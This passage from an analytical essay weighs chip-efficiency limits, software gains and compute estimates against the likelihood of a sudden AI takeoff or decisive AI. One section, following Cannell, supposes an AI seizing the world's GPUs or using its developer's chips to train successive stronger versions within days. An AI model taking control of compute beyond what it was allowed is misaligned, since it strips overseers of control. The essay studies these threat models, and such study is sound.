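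None of these fixes needed a better chip. In his distinction between filling gaps and extending the frontier, they count as filling gaps, because the small model was catching up with what larger ones could already do. But filling such gaps affects how much computation a given capability requires.

Dettmers himself warns that software could make expensive hardware less valuable. He notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached nearly the best performance with few resources, and that better software for running models could remove the large developers' advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that software cannot make up for stalled chips, because large companies can also adopt any methods that let small ones match them.

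The measured trend also counts against the premise. Algorithms that improve threefold a year deliver more than two years of growth in power and chip efficiency in

2 × ln 4.2 ÷ ln 3 = 2.6 years.

That trend may not continue, and part of it may depend on having more computation for experiments. The remaining room for improvement matters more than the current rate.

### Forethought's accounting

Forethought estimates how far each factor could rise without human constraints such as regulation. The last column divides each total by recent growth rates.

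| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis | Years at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, current paradigm | 2 | Ho and colleagues' 200-fold gain | 16 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | 11 |
| Software | 12 | comparison with human learning, plus judgement | 25 |

Together these come to 19 orders of magnitude, only 2 of them from chip efficiency. If Frank and Edwards are right that conventional gates can improve only twofold, the total falls to about 17. So on Forethought's figures, most of the room for growth would remain even if chips stopped becoming more efficient.

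The production figure is physically possible but remote. The factor of 100 comes from Forethought's estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise to 10 to 30 percent. Growth beyond that would require an enormous expansion of energy supply. The factor of 3,000 comes from solar power. Multiplying the world's primary energy use of 15,800 GW by 3,000 gives 4.7e16 W, more than a quarter of the 1.7e17 W of sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought adds another nine orders of magnitude for solar power in space, which would capture all the energy the sun emits.

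The software figure is the largest and has the weakest support. It starts with a gap of five orders of magnitude between the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime and the 1e29 FLOP assumed for GPT-6. Forethought got the GPT-6 number by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and it treats a FLOP in GPT-6 as worth as much as one in the brain. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways to do better than the brain, and takes a midpoint of 12 for the total.

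Both numbers in the first part are uncertain. On recent trends, the largest training runs of 2026 use around 1e27 FLOP, not 1e29, which reduces the gap to three orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s over 1e9 seconds, gives a lifetime total of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, so the gap from 1e27 could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude.

The calculation also assumes that the AI and the brain are equally capable. If today's models fall short of people in important ways, matching people with current methods would take more than 1e27 FLOP, and the gap would be wider. A higher estimate of the training requirement therefore implies more room for better software. Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP for full automation, for example, is 12 orders of magnitude more than a brain uses in a lifetime.

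However, evolution supplied the brain's structure and learning rules, and AI developers may have to repeat some of evolution's search. Learning within a lifetime shows that a very efficient learner can exist, but not that researchers can find one with little computation.

The second part, the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, is Davidson and Houlden's judgement. They reason that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that training data could be much better, and that evolution was a blind search under biological constraints. These are good reasons to expect some gain, but they don't establish how large it would be. With a starting point of 1e27 FLOP, the whole software estimate is 5 to 15 orders of magnitude with this part and 1 to 5 without it. Even the lowest figure, a tenfold gain, is as large as the entire improvement in chips under the low ceiling.

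### Cannell, Yudkowsky and a sudden takeoff

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on neural networks and GPU programming, makes a narrower claim. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he argues against "foom", in which an AI improves itself from the level of one person to that of a civilisation within hours or days. Such a jump would need many orders of magnitude more hardware or much better software, and he thinks there is too little room for gains in either. He does not deny that AGI is possible, or even that it is near.

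Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Cannell quotes at length, thinks there is plenty of room for improvement. Neurons pump thousands of ions across their membranes to restore their ability to fire, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He also argues that chips can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while a brain manages about a hundred, so a skilled designer could build intelligence that needs fewer total operations.

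Cannell replies that a chip doing one step at a time wastes nearly all its transistors, and that the systems now approaching AGI are highly parallel, like the brain. On energy, he assumes that the brain performs 1e14 synaptic operations per second on 10 W, or 1e-13 J each. A millionfold improvement would leave

1e-13 ÷ 1e6 = 1e-19 J,

or about 24 kT. A single reliable switch in a conventional chip needs about 64 kT, and an arithmetic operation needs many switches. Cannell is therefore right that conventional logic cannot beat the brain by a factor of a million. A reversible computer might, but he expects it to be slow, large or otherwise impractical.

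The possible gain over the brain's efficiency is less than a millionfold, but its size depends on how one counts the brain's work. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling, an FP4 operation would take 0.21 fJ, about 470 times less than a synaptic operation at 100 fJ. But Cannell also estimates that the brain's sparse activity is worth perhaps 1e16 dense FLOP/s, or 1 fJ per operation. By that count, a chip at the ceiling would be only about five times as efficient as the brain, and Rubin, at 51 fJ, uses 51 times as much energy per operation as the brain does. The claim that brain-level chips would have little left to gain therefore depends largely on a conversion factor of 100 between synaptic operations and dense FLOP, which nobody has measured well.

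### The dispute over wires

Cannell claimed in earlier work on brain efficiency that energy losses in chip wiring are already near the lowest they will ever be. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, objects that only erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

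Cannell replied in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that conventional circuits do turn the full energy of each bit into heat. Light could avoid this, but its wavelength is too long for the dense wiring inside a chip. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* agrees with him to this extent, noting that he claimed a limit only for non-exotic designs.

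*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* raises a more damaging objection, because it applies to ordinary wires. Cannell accurately describes how today's chips lose energy, but designers could send much smaller signals along the wires, so energy loss in long wires is not near its physical minimum.

That post expresses doubt that the disagreement matters for AI risk. This seems right for a takeoff within days. New chips take months or years to design and manufacture, so an AI that discovered how to make wires far more efficient could not use the discovery in that time. Cannell's conclusion about hardware therefore holds even if he is wrong about wires.

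### How far could an AI get in a week?

With new chips out of reach, a rapidly improving AI would have to use existing ones. Cannell calculated what it could do if it seized every high-end GPU in the world. He put their number at no more than a million when he wrote. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, a million GPUs could perform 8.6e25 FLOP a day, or 6e26 a week. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP and that each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. If human level takes 1e26 FLOP, the next level needs 1e27, which is more than the GPUs could perform in a week. If it takes 1e24, the AI could get through two further levels and part of a third in that time.

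That bound has since loosened. One gigawatt of Rubin chips at 40 percent utilisation performs 7.7e25 FLOP a day, nearly as much as Cannell's entire world supply. If a developer had 4 GW of them, it could perform 1e27 FLOP in

1e27 ÷ (4 × 7.7e25) = 3.2 days.

An AI inside such a company would not have to rent or steal other people's chips. The example assumes more usable computing power than a real developer would have, since much of a real developer's capacity consists of older chips and serves customers. Cannell also points out that each year without a takeoff makes a later one harder, because people with better AI are harder to overtake.

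His case against sudden software gains is weaker. Similar neural circuits evolved in several distant lineages, and AI researchers have rediscovered much the same solutions, so he doubts that a radically better design is waiting to be found. He also notes that video game programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new machine. These examples suggest smooth progress rather than a sudden leap. But the largest training runs of 2026 probably exceed the top of his range for human-level AI. If that range is right, current algorithms still learn less efficiently than a brain and have room to improve.

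### Whether decisive capability needs more than remains

Published estimates of the training compute needed for decisive AI range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms have since lowered the requirement by an unknown amount. The argument assumes that decisive AI needs more compute than the remaining efficiency gains can provide, which is true at the upper end of this range and false at the lower end.

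One objection to this argument, made in a reply to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, is that an exceptionally intelligent mind can develop on at most 3 MWh of energy, which is what a 20 W brain uses in 17 years. One gigawatt-year is 8.8 million MWh, enough for 2.9 million such minds. So human-level intelligence does not physically require much energy, whatever the efficiency of conventional chips. This does not show that silicon can learn with as little energy, or that any number of human-level minds would be decisive.

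Dettmers' conclusion rests partly on his argument that true AGI would have to do physical work as well as cognitive work. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. But an AI that couldn't do physical work could still be decisive if cognitive work such as research, hacking or weapon design were enough.

### Whether ample headroom makes decisive AI likely

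The opposite inference, from large headroom in chip efficiency to decisive AI, is no stronger. More efficient chips would make more computation affordable, but, as Cannell notes, the algorithm determines whether 1e25 FLOP produces "an AGI or a weather simulation or noise". *The case for AGI by 2030* allows that AI might remain a tool because it cannot handle long, poorly defined work that depends on context. If no one knows how to solve that problem, chips 100 times more efficient might only make inadequate systems cheaper to run.

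A rough calculation shows that adopting a more pessimistic or optimistic ceiling only modestly changes the probability that enough computation will be available. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1e28 and 1e41 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, each additional order of magnitude of computation covers 1 ÷ 13, or about 8 percent, of the possibilities. The low and central ceilings differ by a factor of 13, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, so choosing between them changes the probability by about 9 percentage points. The even distribution is only an illustration, but any distribution that wide gives similarly modest results.

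Decisive power may also depend on a lead over rivals, and more efficient chips do not create a lead if everyone can buy them. Dettmers expects the benefits of AI to come more from wide adoption than from owning the best model. If he is right that frontier progress is about to slow, followers would have time to catch up. A low ceiling might then keep competitors close together and so prevent a decisive advantage, even if AI became very capable.

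### Cost, speed and final capability

A ceiling affects cost most directly. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a year-long run to Davidson's full automation in 2032 would need 37 million Rubin chips drawing 67 GW. The electricity would cost about $59 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with less than $0.5 billion for the same run on chips at the central ceiling. More efficient chips would let many more organisations attempt a run that only governments and the largest companies could otherwise attempt.

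How a near ceiling affects the speed of an AI takeoff depends on what drives the takeoff. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or expands chip production. Only the chip-design loop depends on how much further FLOP/J can rise, and it would soon end if conventional chips can improve only tenfold. AI could still improve its own software on existing hardware, and this could happen fastest because it needs no new factories. Chip production would also keep expanding, at the pace of factory construction.

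The efficiency ceiling affects final capability least, because it limits operations per joule, not total operations. A developer whose chips are one-tenth as efficient can perform the same number of operations by using ten times the power or by training for ten years instead of one. The delay could make the developer lose a race against rivals, but the developer could still reach the same capability.
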